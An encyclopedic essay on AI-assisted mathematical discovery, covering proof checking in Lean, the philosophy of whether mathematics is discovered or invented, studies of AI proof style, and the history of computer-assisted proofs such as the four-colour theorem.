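# AI-assisted mathematical discovery: whether its risks are distinctive, and whether the validity of a proof depends on how it was found

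## Proof, checking and the process of discovery

AI-assisted mathematical discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to find new theorems, proofs and counterexamples. Computers have supplied parts of proofs since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on one to prove that four colours are enough for any map. By 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems themselves. On 8 September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down under an outside force. The mathematician Hales (2026) recounts in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the proof came with a version that a computer can check line by line.

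Such results have started two debates. The first is about whether a theorem's standing depends on how its proof was found. The second is about whether mathematics that AI finds, often inside companies and away from journals, carries dangers that the same mathematics from people would not. The answers to both depend on what a proof is and what it takes to check one.

### Informal and formal proof

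The proofs in journals and textbooks are informal. Mathematicians write them for one another and leave the routine steps to the reader. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, it is enough to write 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). A formal proof is written in a logical language in which a machine can check every step. It would also have to define "even", cite the law of arithmetic that allows the 2 to be factored out, and justify each step from the axioms. Either kind of proof is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises by correct steps.

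The usual account of how informal and formal proofs relate, which philosophers call the Standard View, is that an informal proof is correct if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2024), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, dispute that this kind of correctness is what makes proofs valuable to mathematicians, but they do not expect anyone to find a widely accepted proof that no formal system could capture.

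Formal proofs have so many steps that hardly anyone writes them by hand. Mathematicians use proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's count holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Until recently people had to translate proofs into formal language themselves. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took them about 20 work-years and came to some 500,000 lines. When AI does the translation, it is called autoformalization. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, that AI had generated in 11 days.

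### What it means for Lean to accept a proof

Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction to Lean for programmers, starts from a theorem about as small as a theorem can be:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  rfl
```

The word `theorem` introduces a claim, here named `two_eq_two`. The statement, 2 = 2, comes after the colon, and the proof comes after `by`. This proof is a single command, `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that a thing is equal to itself. Commands like this, which Lean users call tactics, are small programs that build all or part of a proof. If the statement were 2 = 3, `rfl` would fail and Lean would report an error.

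The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a formal proof. A tactic may contain mistakes or search blindly through thousands of possibilities, but the kernel checks only the finished proof. An unintentional bug in a tactic therefore should not cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, when Lean accepts a proof, it guarantees only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Abramov illustrates this by adding an axiom that 2 = 3. Lean then correctly accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 6, because this follows from the added axiom. Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal and stands in for a proof the user means to write later. A command that prints the axioms behind a theorem reveals both added axioms and uses of `sorry`. For an ordinary proof,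 it should list no axioms beyond three standard ones.

No such command can show whether the formal statement means what its readers take it to mean. The manual treats that as a separate question, which someone who knows the subject has to settle by reading the definitions. The kernel is also software, so it can have faults.

### Discovery and justification

Lean's division of labour, in which tactics search for a proof and the kernel checks it, has a much older counterpart. Archimedes wrote that certain things first became clear to him by a mechanical method, but that he had to prove them by geometry afterwards because the method did not amount to a proof. MacTutor's *Archimedes on mechanical and geometric methods* reproduces the passage. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the logician Frege separated the question of how we gradually arrived at a proposition from that of how we can give it the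 most secure foundation. He thought that the foundation depends on the proposition itself, though different people may arrive at it in different ways.

Reichenbach gave the distinction its modern names in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He illustrated it with the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how he presents it to a public, calling the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification. He assigned discovery to psychology and held that the theory of knowledge had to deal only with justification. Karl Popper similarly wrote, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. Richardson, in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, stresses a part of Reichenbach's view that bears on proofs nobody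 has read. On Richardson's reading, justification is communal and needs a public whose members share a language and can check one another.

Later philosophers objected to the view that discovery is a flash of insight beyond rational study. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even they agree that no way of arriving at an idea guarantees that it is correct.

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on it. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the standard reason this is a mistake. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, regardless of who makes it or why.

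By the end of 1987, Robert Thomason had spent three years on a problem in algebraic K-theory and had worked out all but one step. According to Weibel's *Robert W. Thomason*, on 22 January 1988 he dreamed that a friend who had recently died told him how to complete it. He woke and worked out the argument. A reader who doubts the theorem can check Thomason's written proof without considering the dream. Such cases suggest the view that a theorem is no less proved because it came from a dream, a guess or a machine.

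### Cole's factorization

In 1644 Marin Mersenne, a French friar, published a list of exponents n for which he believed 2ⁿ − 1 to be prime. The number 67 was on it. In the nineteenth century Édouard Lucas devised a test for whether a given number is prime, and his calculations indicated that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not. But his method does not produce the factors. Anyone who doubted the verdict had to trust Lucas's arithmetic or do it again. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, supplied the factors:

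2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147573952589676412927 = 193707721 × 761838257287

Cole's search for factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 was laborious. He first sifted the numbers up to sixteen million, relying partly on an assumption he had not proved, and found none. He then tried to write 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a difference of two squares, a² − b², which factors as (a − b)(a + b). He could work out which remainders a might leave on division by certain smaller numbers, and one combination of them gave a = 1323536760x + 1160932384 for some whole number x. More sifting left x = 287, which makes a = 381015982504 and b = 380822274783. The factors are therefore a − b = 193707721 and a + b = 761838257287.

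A sceptic needs none of this. It is enough to multiply the factors and compare the product with 2⁶⁷ − 1. Had Cole dreamed the factors, or misapplied his own method and been lucky, the multiplication would come out the same. It proves that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite. (It does not prove that the two factors are themselves prime, which takes a further argument.)

In a well-known story, Cole presented the result to the American Mathematical Society in silence, doing both calculations on the blackboard and sitting down to applause. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces the story to Eric Temple Bell, whose anecdotes historians tend to distrust, and notes that the society's *Bulletin* mentions no ovation. Bell is also the only source for the claim that the search took Cole "three years of Sundays". A computer now finds the same two numbers in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*.

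Cole's case is unusually clear because his result was so much easier to check than to find. This is not true of most proofs. A reader of a several-hundred-page argument is more like Lucas's readers, who had to either repeat a long piece of work or rely on the person who had done it.

### Five things that "the process matters" can mean

People who say the process behind a proof matters may mean that it affects whether the proof is valid, how strongly we should believe it is valid, whether anyone understands it, who deserves credit for it, or who has the result first. Someone can accept some of these claims and reject the rest.

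As with Cole's factors, the correctness of a proof does not depend on where it came from if all its steps are on the page. The question is harder when the proof includes a report of a process, such as a statement that a computer has checked the remaining cases. That report serves as a premise, so a reader has reason to ask about the computer. Since the four-colour theorem was proved, people have disputed whether such proofs are surveyable, meaning short and clear enough for a person to check as a whole.

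Whether to believe a proof can reasonably depend on its origin, even though its validity does not. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument: a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar's argument may be valid. Until someone has gone through a proof, it works much like testimony. On Klement's analysis, if a process usually yields true beliefs, it is no fallacy to infer that a belief it produced is probably true. The reverse inference, from an unreliable process to a false belief, is weaker. A toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time, so learning that a belief came from the toy removes a reason for holding it without showing that it is false.

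Lean's manual applies this thinking to software by recommending different checks for honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, and malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the user. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. To guard against a seriously malicious proof, the user should write the theorem statement in a trusted environment and run the proof through a separate tool. The tool builds the proof in isolation, confirms that it proves that statement, and replays it through Lean's kernel or an independently written checker, or both. Provenance, the record of who or what produced a proof and how, determines here how much checking is prudent but does not affect whether the proof is valid.

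Everyone can know that a proof is valid without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. The mathematician William Thurston thought that this lack of understanding, more than doubt about correctness, explained the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof. Weatherall and Wolfson go further, holding that a proof no human mathematician can understand does not contribute to what mathematicians are doing. How a proof is found affects understanding indirectly, through the kind of text the process tends to produce. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), which compares AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements*, reports mathematicians' complaints that AI proofs are hard to interpret and dwell on trivial details. It also finds that AI and human proofs are more likely to diverge where the proof is more complex.

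*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) sets aside the difference in style by considering two hypothetical, identical papers, one produced entirely by AI and the other without AI. Both are equally easy to follow, but readers of the human paper could once presume that somebody had worked through its ideas, and AI authorship removes that presumption. This seems right, though a person can repair the loss by studying the paper.

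Thomason listed the friend from his dream, Thomas Trobaugh, as a coauthor of the paper, a choice that makes no difference to the theorem. With AI, credit has practical consequences. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), a paper on AI-guided proofs in the theory of Banach spaces, warns that if work earns less recognition because AI played a decisive part in it, authors will have an incentive to tell its history selectively. Readers would then lose information they need to decide how much to trust a proof.

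When Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1903, it made little practical difference who had the result first, because nobody stood to lose anything. Corry describes how this changed once encryption systems such as RSA came to depend on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 1997, a team under Samuel Wagstaff factored a 167-digit number using about 100,000 hours of computer time, and Wagstaff told the press that such work was essential to developing secure codes. If a number protects someone's messages, keeping its factors secret doesn't affect whether they are correct, but it makes them much more useful to whoever has them.

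### Distinctive risk

A risk of AI-assisted discovery is distinctive if it would be absent, or much smaller, had people found the same result and published it in the usual way. Suppose an AI system finds a fast way to factor large numbers. Codes that rely on factoring would be in trouble even if a professor had published the method in a journal, so much of the danger comes from the mathematics. If the company running the system has the method to itself for six months, that creates a risk that ordinary publication would have avoided. But a government agency with human mathematicians could keep the same secret, which suggests that this risk comes from the secrecy and not from the use of AI. The comparison changes both who finds the result and how it is published, so it helps to vary them one at a time. It also doesn't specify when people would have found the result. If they would have needed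 another thirty years, AI has brought the danger forward, and one has to decide whether that counts as a distinctive risk.

There are two broad positions on what such comparisons will show. One is that AI discovery continues existing mathematical practice with new tools. Mathematicians have long used whatever helped, from Cole's tables of remainders to Wagstaff's computers, and the results face the same checks as any others. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* leans this way, arguing that progress depends on testing ideas with the strongest tools available and that a norm against using AI could delay the solution of important problems. On this view, an AI-generated proof is normally the start of a mathematical process in which people still have to verify the argument, find the idea in it and explain it to others.

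The other position is that AI discovery brings risks of its own. Someone who holds it can still accept that AI proofs are as valid as any others. They may worry about an opaque prover, a system whose route to its proofs people cannot follow, or about formal proofs that run to millions of lines and are produced faster than anyone could read them. Weatherall and Wolfson worry about how a turn to machine-driven methods would affect older mathematical activities, such as finding good definitions, which they think give proofs much of their value. And if only a few companies can run the strongest systems, those companies may be the first to hold results on which other people's security depends.

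## Whether mathematics is discovered or invented

People naturally say that Cole found the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, as if the factors had been there before he looked. If all of mathematics is like that, an AI system that proves a theorem has found something that was already true. Some philosophers and mathematicians think instead that people make mathematics, by constructing objects in thought or by settling how to use their concepts. If they are right, it is less clear what a machine has done when it produces a proof that nobody has read.

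### Realism

Realists hold that mathematical statements are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Most also hold the stronger view, called platonism, that these statements describe objects, such as numbers and sets, that exist outside space and time.

In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), Frege compared the mathematician to a geographer, who cannot create things at will but can only discover what is there and name it. He allowed that people choose which part of the world's water to call the North Sea, but once they have chosen, its area is a matter of fact. Frege thought numbers were objective in the same way.

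The English mathematician G. H. Hardy took a similar view in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He believed that mathematical reality lies outside us and that theorems are "simply our notes of our observations". The number 317 is prime, he wrote, because mathematical reality is built that way, not because of how our minds are shaped. But he added that readers who disliked this philosophy could change the language with very little effect on his conclusions.

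Kurt Gödel extended realism to infinite sets, where it is harder to accept. His test case was the continuum hypothesis, Georg Cantor's conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed that it cannot be disproved from the standard axioms of set theory, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that it cannot be proved from them either. Gödel thought the hypothesis had to be true or false, so if the axioms left it open, they described the world of sets incompletely. *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (2025) discusses the essay in which he argued this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* sums up his position as the view that mathematics is a descriptive science.

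For a realist, then, a theorem that a machine proves was already true, but it does not follow that the machine discovered it. A telescope does not discover a planet, and a realist may think that discovery needs someone who understands what has been found. The continuum hypothesis also shows a limit of proof. A machine might prove it from some new axiom, but someone would still have to judge whether the axiom was true.

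### Benacerraf's problem

Realism makes it hard to explain how anyone knows any mathematics. Paul Benacerraf set out the difficulty in *Mathematical Truth* (1973), using two sentences: "There are at least three large cities older than New York" and "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17". (A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 28 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.) The sentences seem to have the same form, so if the first is true because of certain cities, the second should be true because of certain numbers. But people know about cities because cities affect them, through sight, maps and records. Numbers have no location and affect nothing, so explaining mathematical truth in the same way as truth about cities leaves mathematical knowledge unexplained. Saying that a mathematical statement is true if it has a proof avoids this problem, but then "true" no longer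 means what it means for cities.

Benacerraf assumed that knowing something requires a causal connection to it, an assumption many philosophers no longer accept. Hartry Field later restated the problem without it. In his version, a realist must explain why mathematicians' beliefs about numbers are mostly correct, given that numbers had no influence on those beliefs.

Gödel thought we have "something like a perception" of sets, because the axioms force themselves on us as true. Critics reply that a good feel for mathematics, built up through practice, would explain the same experience without a special faculty. Another worry is that people's intuitions could develop differently and lead them to axioms with conflicting implications for the continuum hypothesis. W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam instead argued that we should believe in numbers because they are indispensable to our best scientific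 theories. This argument gives less support to the parts of mathematics that science never uses.

AI makes part of the problem look easier. A language model can prove theorems and Lean's kernel can check the proofs, but nobody supposes that either one perceives sets. So getting reliably from axioms to theorems requires no contact with abstract objects. But people chose the axioms, and Benacerraf's question about how they could know that the axioms are true is as hard as before.

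### Brouwer's intuitionism

L. E. J. Brouwer, a Dutch mathematician, denied that mathematical objects exist apart from the mind. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) recounts that he thought mathematics came before both language and logic. He traced it to the experience of time, in which one moment gives way to another while memory keeps the first. If the contents of the moments are removed, the bare idea of two things remains, and the mind can build the whole numbers from it. Frege had argued the opposite in 1874, saying that the basic principles of arithmetic cannot come from intuition because intuition does not capture what is quantitative about things (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege*).

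Intuitionism changes which proofs are acceptable. If a mathematical statement is true only once someone has a construction that proves it, we can't assume the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false and which ordinary mathematics uses constantly. One of Brouwer's examples was whether the digits 0123456789 appear in a row somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. In his lifetime, nobody found this sequence or proved that it never appears. A realist would say that it either appears or doesn't, but Brouwer would not assert this.

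In 1997 Yasumasa Kanada's team in Tokyo used a computer to find the sequence 0123456789 in π, starting at decimal place 17,387,594,880. A realist can say that the computer found what was already there. How Brouwer's view applies is less clear, because he took a construction to be a mental act, and no one can go through seventeen billion digits in their head. On a strict reading of his view, the computer constructed nothing, and its output is at best a set of instructions for a construction that no one could complete.

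Later constructivists relaxed this. Brouwer's student Arend Heyting wrote formal rules for intuitionistic logic. Under these rules, a proof of "A or B" must contain a proof of A or a proof of B, and a proof of "if A then B" must be a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B. Such a method is in effect a computer program. Lean is built on this correspondence between proofs and programs, so on the relaxed view a machine can make a mathematical construction as well as a person can.

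An intuitionist could still reject most AI-generated Lean proofs. One of Lean's three standard axioms is the axiom of choice, which in Lean implies the law of excluded middle, a principle intuitionists reject. The objection would apply equally to a human proof that used the same axiom.

### Wittgenstein on proof and concepts

In the posthumously published *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that the mathematician is "an inventor, not a discoverer". He thought a proof changes our concepts. Suppose someone counts 12 apples, counts another 12, puts them together and counts 25. People would conclude that somebody miscounted or added an apple, not that 12 + 12 is sometimes 25. The equation serves as a rule for judging counts, and a proof leads people to adopt such a rule. In Wittgenstein's view, the connections a proof makes do not exist before the proof.

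One objection to this view is that it separates theorems from the conjectures they settle. If Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem changed the concepts involved, it seems that Wiles did not prove what Fermat had claimed. Another objection is that people do not feel free to accept or reject the rule, since anyone who has learned to add is already committed to 12 + 12 = 24. Wittgenstein's defenders answer that no rule determines its own application, and that one answer is right and another wrong only because people share a practice of adding.

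If Wittgenstein is right, a machine that prints a proof has neither found nor made anything until people adopt the proof. It is unclear what counts as adopting it. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, stresses that Wittgenstein did not require a proof to be short or easy, only that people be able to reproduce it and recognise it as the same proof. Engineers might rely on a theorem whose proof Lean has accepted but nobody has read. They would be using the theorem as a rule, which is what a theorem is for on Wittgenstein's account, but none of them could reproduce the proof.

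### Lakatos and the picture frame

Imre Lakatos wrote *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) as a conversation between a teacher and his pupils about a formula of Leonhard Euler's. Take a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and let V, E and F be the numbers of its vertices, edges and faces. The formula is

V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

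1. Imagine that the solid is hollow, with a rubber surface. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat. It is now enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same.
3. Take the triangles away one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes either an edge and a face, or two edges, a vertex and a face. V − E + F again stays the same.
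4. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face removed at the start gives 2.

A pupil then produces a picture frame made of four bevelled bars that meet in diagonal joints at the corners. Each joint has 4 vertices and each bar has 4 long faces, so there are 16 vertices and 16 faces. There are 16 edges along the bars and 16 around the joints, or 32 altogether. So V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. The proof fails at the first step, because a frame with one face missing cannot be stretched flat.

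The pupils disagree about what to do. One insists that a frame is not a polyhedron and tightens the definition to exclude it. A more cautious response is to claim the formula only for convex solids, which have no dents or holes, but this excludes many dented solids for which the formula also holds. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof, find the step that failed and write it into the theorem as a condition. The formula then applies to polyhedra that can be stretched flat once a face is removed. Nobody had this concept at the start, and it came from trying to prove the formula and from the frame that was a counterexample to it.

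Even the arithmetic depends on what counts as a face. If the front and back of the frame are flat instead of bevelled, no edges cross the corners, and the front and back are each a single face with a hole in it. The count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and the formula holds after all. But allowing faces with holes creates new exceptions, such as a cube with a smaller cube standing in the middle of its top, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

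This example separates two things that the question "discovered or invented?" conflates. People choose whether to count a frame as a polyhedron and a ring as a face, but those choices then determine whether the frame comes to 0 or 2. Similarly, people choose where to draw the boundary of Frege's North Sea, but then have to measure its area.

A realist may reply that some choices are better than others, and that mathematicians discover which ones are. Mathematicians now use a wider formula, V − E + F = 2 − 2h, for solids whose surface is in one piece and whose faces have no holes. Here h is the number of holes through the solid. The frame is no longer an exception, because it fits this formula with h = 1. Someone who thinks concepts are inventions can answer that the wider formula is better because it serves mathematicians' purposes. Lakatos held that mathematics is a product of human activity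 that acquires a certain autonomy from the people who produced it, a view that partly agrees with both positions.

Lakatos's account suggests that a machine's proof is an early step in a longer process, in which others look for counterexamples and revise the definitions. The account doesn't require those others to be human. But a machine that only settles questions would contribute little. Enayat describes such an imaginary machine, named PYTHIAGORA by the mathematician Yehuda Rav, that could decide any properly stated problem. If it were asked whether V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, it would answer no, but this would bring nobody closer to the more general formula.

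*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes a July 2026 lecture in which Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that year, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose insightful definitions as well as proofs. The paper replies that even correct proofs of famous problems do not by themselves justify that prediction. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a June paper from a project that tests AI systems on solved but unpublished problems, states that finding the right definitions and conjectures is at least as important as proving things, but it has no concrete proposal for measuring how good AI is at finding them.

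### Whether AI proofs are evidence

Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman suggest in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) that AI agents exploring "Platonic mathematical worlds" might provide evidence about whether mathematics is discovered or invented. Two studies from late 2026 compare AI and human proofs in enough detail to show what such evidence might look like.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, published in November, compares proofs by three AI models with those in Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 proved all 465 propositions three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra proved them once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of the postulates, common notions, definitions and earlier propositions it could cite, but not Euclid's proof. The paper compares each AI proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's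 English edition by dividing the number of items both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5.

The average was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus and 0.37 between a run of Opus and Heath. The AI proofs relied more on basic material. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and common notions, compared with 13% of Heath's. For example, Proposition 18 of Book V states that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Euclid proves this by contradiction, using three earlier theorems. The AI proof cites none of them and works directly from the definition of proportion. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

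The headline comparison is weaker evidence of a general AI style than it looks. The 0.68 comes from one model run three times, and one person who wrote out the same proofs three times would presumably also be consistent. Comparisons between different models did show the same overall pattern, but much of the gap from Heath comes from how fully a proof lists what it uses. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's route with more or less detail, and 27% took a different route, compared with 7% for Fable and 35% for Astra. The human side of the comparison is also a single text. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (2026) quotes the French translators of *The Nine Chapters*, a classic of ancient Chinese mathematics, who regard its style of reasoning as radically different from that of the *Elements*. Perhaps an AI proof is no further from Euclid than some human proofs are.

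Aryal's study, from October, looks at how well formal proofs are organised. Suppose a proof needs the same ten-step argument in three places. The author can write it out three times, or prove it once as an intermediate claim and cite it three times, which is shorter. Aryal took 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and compared them with Mathlib. For each proof, a program worked out three sizes: S, with every intermediate claim removed and its argument copied in wherever it was needed; A, with the author's own claims put to their best use; and G, with a claim for every repeated argument that was worth stating once. The share of the available compression that the authors achieved is

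(sum of log₂(S/A) over all proofs) / (sum of log₂(S/G) over all proofs)

It was 31% for OpenAI's library and 73% for Mathlib. The AI proofs had intermediate claims, but 40% of the proofs were longer with those claims than they would have been without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib, mostly because they included claims that were used only once.

Mathlib is a demanding standard, since reviewers polish its proofs before accepting them. Two human research projects scored 61%. Some of the difference also comes from automated tactics, which write long, repetitive stretches of proof that no author can tidy. Among proofs that used no such automation, the gap was narrower but remained, with OpenAI at 55%, the human research projects at 82% and Mathlib at 86%. The gap matters less for length than the percentages suggest, because sharing repeated arguments could halve only about 2% of the proofs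 in any collection. The measure counts only exact repetition, so it also misses the kind of lemma that mathematicians value most, a general statement that applies to several different cases.

These findings hardly bear on whether mathematics is discovered, though they could matter a good deal to someone who has to read the proofs. Realism is a claim about which statements are true, and a true statement can have many different proofs. The resemblance between AI runs does not support realism either. As Klowden and Tao (2026) point out in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, the models' training data includes proofs that people found in the traditional way, so models may agree because they learned from the same people. The models also used definitions that Euclid had already chosen, so neither study examines the choice of concepts, which, given Lakatos's example, is what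 most of the remaining disagreement is about.

Separate discovery of the same fact does not show that mathematics is discovered rather than invented, because people working under the same fixed rules should reach the same results even if people invented the rules. Two chess players who separately analyse a position, for example, will agree that it is checkmate in three moves if neither makes a mistake in the analysis. A recent case of separate discovery is from December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they did not name the algorithms. Ancient Greek and Chinese mathematicians, who both knew how the sides of a right-angled triangle are related, are a better example of independence than two language models trained on much the same text, but even they had similar reasons to measure land and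 buildings.

A more informative experiment would be to train systems on no human mathematics and see which definitions they arrived at. If they came up with vertices, edges and holes, that would be some evidence that these concepts don't merely reflect human interests. The experiment would be hard to interpret, because its designers would have to choose what to reward, and that choice could build in their own idea of a good concept.

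## Computer calculation in proofs, 1976 to 2014

Mathematicians and philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read in full long before AI systems wrote proofs. The argument began with Appel and Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, which Francis Guthrie had conjectured in 1852. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Part of the proof was a computer calculation too long for anyone to do by hand. The rest of the method came from a failed proof a century earlier.

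### Kempe's failed proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister, tried to prove by contradiction that four colours are enough for any map. He supposed that some maps need five, and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for any smaller map. He showed that every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. He then tried to show that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain such a country, which would mean that no map needs five colours.

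Suppose a smallest map that needs five colours contains a country with four neighbours. We can shrink that country to a point, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. Otherwise they are, say, red, green, blue and yellow, in that order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, we collect all the red and blue countries that connect to it in a chain. If the chain does not reach the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue throughout it turns the red neighbour blue and frees red. If the chain does reach the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side frees green. Either way, four colours are enough for the whole map, which contradicts the assumption that it needs five.

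Kempe's argument for a country with five neighbours used two colour swaps at once. Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that this part of the proof fails, because one swap can interfere with the other.

### Appel and Haken's proof

A configuration is a small group of countries in a particular arrangement. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them, and a configuration is reducible if the smallest map that needs five colours cannot contain it. An unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem. Kempe's set consisted of a country with two neighbours, one with three, one with four and one with five, and he failed to show that the last was reducible. In an account for general readers, Appel and Haken explain how they replaced that last configuration with about 1,500 larger ones.

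They found these by a method called discharging, which Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Give each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, Euler's formula makes the charges add up to 12, whatever the map. The smallest five-colour map has no country with fewer than five neighbours, so only countries with exactly five have a positive charge. Now let each of these give 1/5 of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more neighbours. The total is still 12, so some country must still be positive, and there are only a few ways this can happen:

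- A country with five neighbours stays positive only if it touches another country with five or six.
- A country with six neighbours starts at 0 and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1 and needs at least six gifts to become positive. Six of the seven countries around it must then have five neighbours each, and two of those six must touch.
- A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, so it stays negative. Larger countries fall further short.

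Every such map therefore contains either two touching countries with five neighbours each, or a country with five neighbours touching one with six. These two configurations form an unavoidable set, but neither is reducible. Appel and Haken changed the rules for moving charge about 500 times until they could reduce every resulting configuration.

The computer tested configurations for reducibility. When a configuration is removed and the rest of the map is coloured with four colours, the countries in the ring around the gap have some pattern of colours. Either that pattern extends across the gap, or swaps like Kempe's might change it into one that does. The program has to consider every pattern the ring could have. The largest rings had 14 countries and almost 200,000 patterns, according to Thomas in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998).

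The computer also helped with discovery. From 1972 Appel and Haken used a program to experiment with discharging, and by 1975 it was combining the tricks they had programmed into it, often in cleverer ways than they would have tried. They then abandoned the program, because every improvement meant rewriting it, and did the final discharging by hand. Their published proof relies on a computer for reducibility but not for discharging, even though they had learned much of what they knew about discharging from the computer experiments.

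Appel and Haken's work took 1,200 hours on three computers, and their proof relied on showing that 1,482 configurations were reducible. Other accounts give totals between 1,476 and 1,936, partly because Appel and Haken later trimmed the set. They had also analysed about 10,000 arrangements by hand. The journal's referees checked the discharging from their notes and the reducibility with a separate program.

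Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, repeat Appel's recollection of a talk that Haken's son gave at Berkeley about the proof of the four-colour theorem. Listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

### Tymoczko's argument

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted this proof had changed what they meant by "proof". As Secco and Pereira reconstruct it, his argument runs:

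1. A proof, as people have traditionally understood it, is convincing, surveyable and formalizable.
2. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing and formalizable, but it is not surveyable, because nobody could go through the reducibility calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians fill the gap by trusting computers, and this trust rests "on the assessment of a complex set of empirical factors", such as how well the machines work.
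4. Running the program is therefore a kind of experiment. The four-colour theorem is the first theorem that people know a posteriori, meaning that their justification rests partly on observation.

Tymoczko concluded that philosophers would have to revise several common beliefs: that we know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it never relies on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

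Much of Tymoczko's argument depends on the word "surveyable", which he used in more than one sense. Secco and Pereira borrow a distinction from the philosopher O. Bradley Bassler, in which a proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can see why steps of that kind would be enough. Appel and Haken's proof is globally surveyable, since it is not hard to see why an unavoidable set of reducible configurations would prove the four-color theorem, but it is not locally surveyable. Appel responded that a worried reader could write a new program and run the check again, so the proof was at least easy to replicate. But scientists also replicate experiments, so Tymoczko could accept this without giving up his conclusion.

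### Replies to Tymoczko

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. If a good mathematician produces an argument too complex for Teller to follow, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and he saw no reason to treat a computer's argument differently. The possibility that the computer made a mistake raises doubt about whether the proof is correct, but does not show that a correct one would be a new kind of proof.

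This answers the claim that the meaning of "proof" has changed. It is a weaker answer to the claim about knowledge, because people could know a theorem a posteriori even if an ordinary proof of it existed in a computer's memory.

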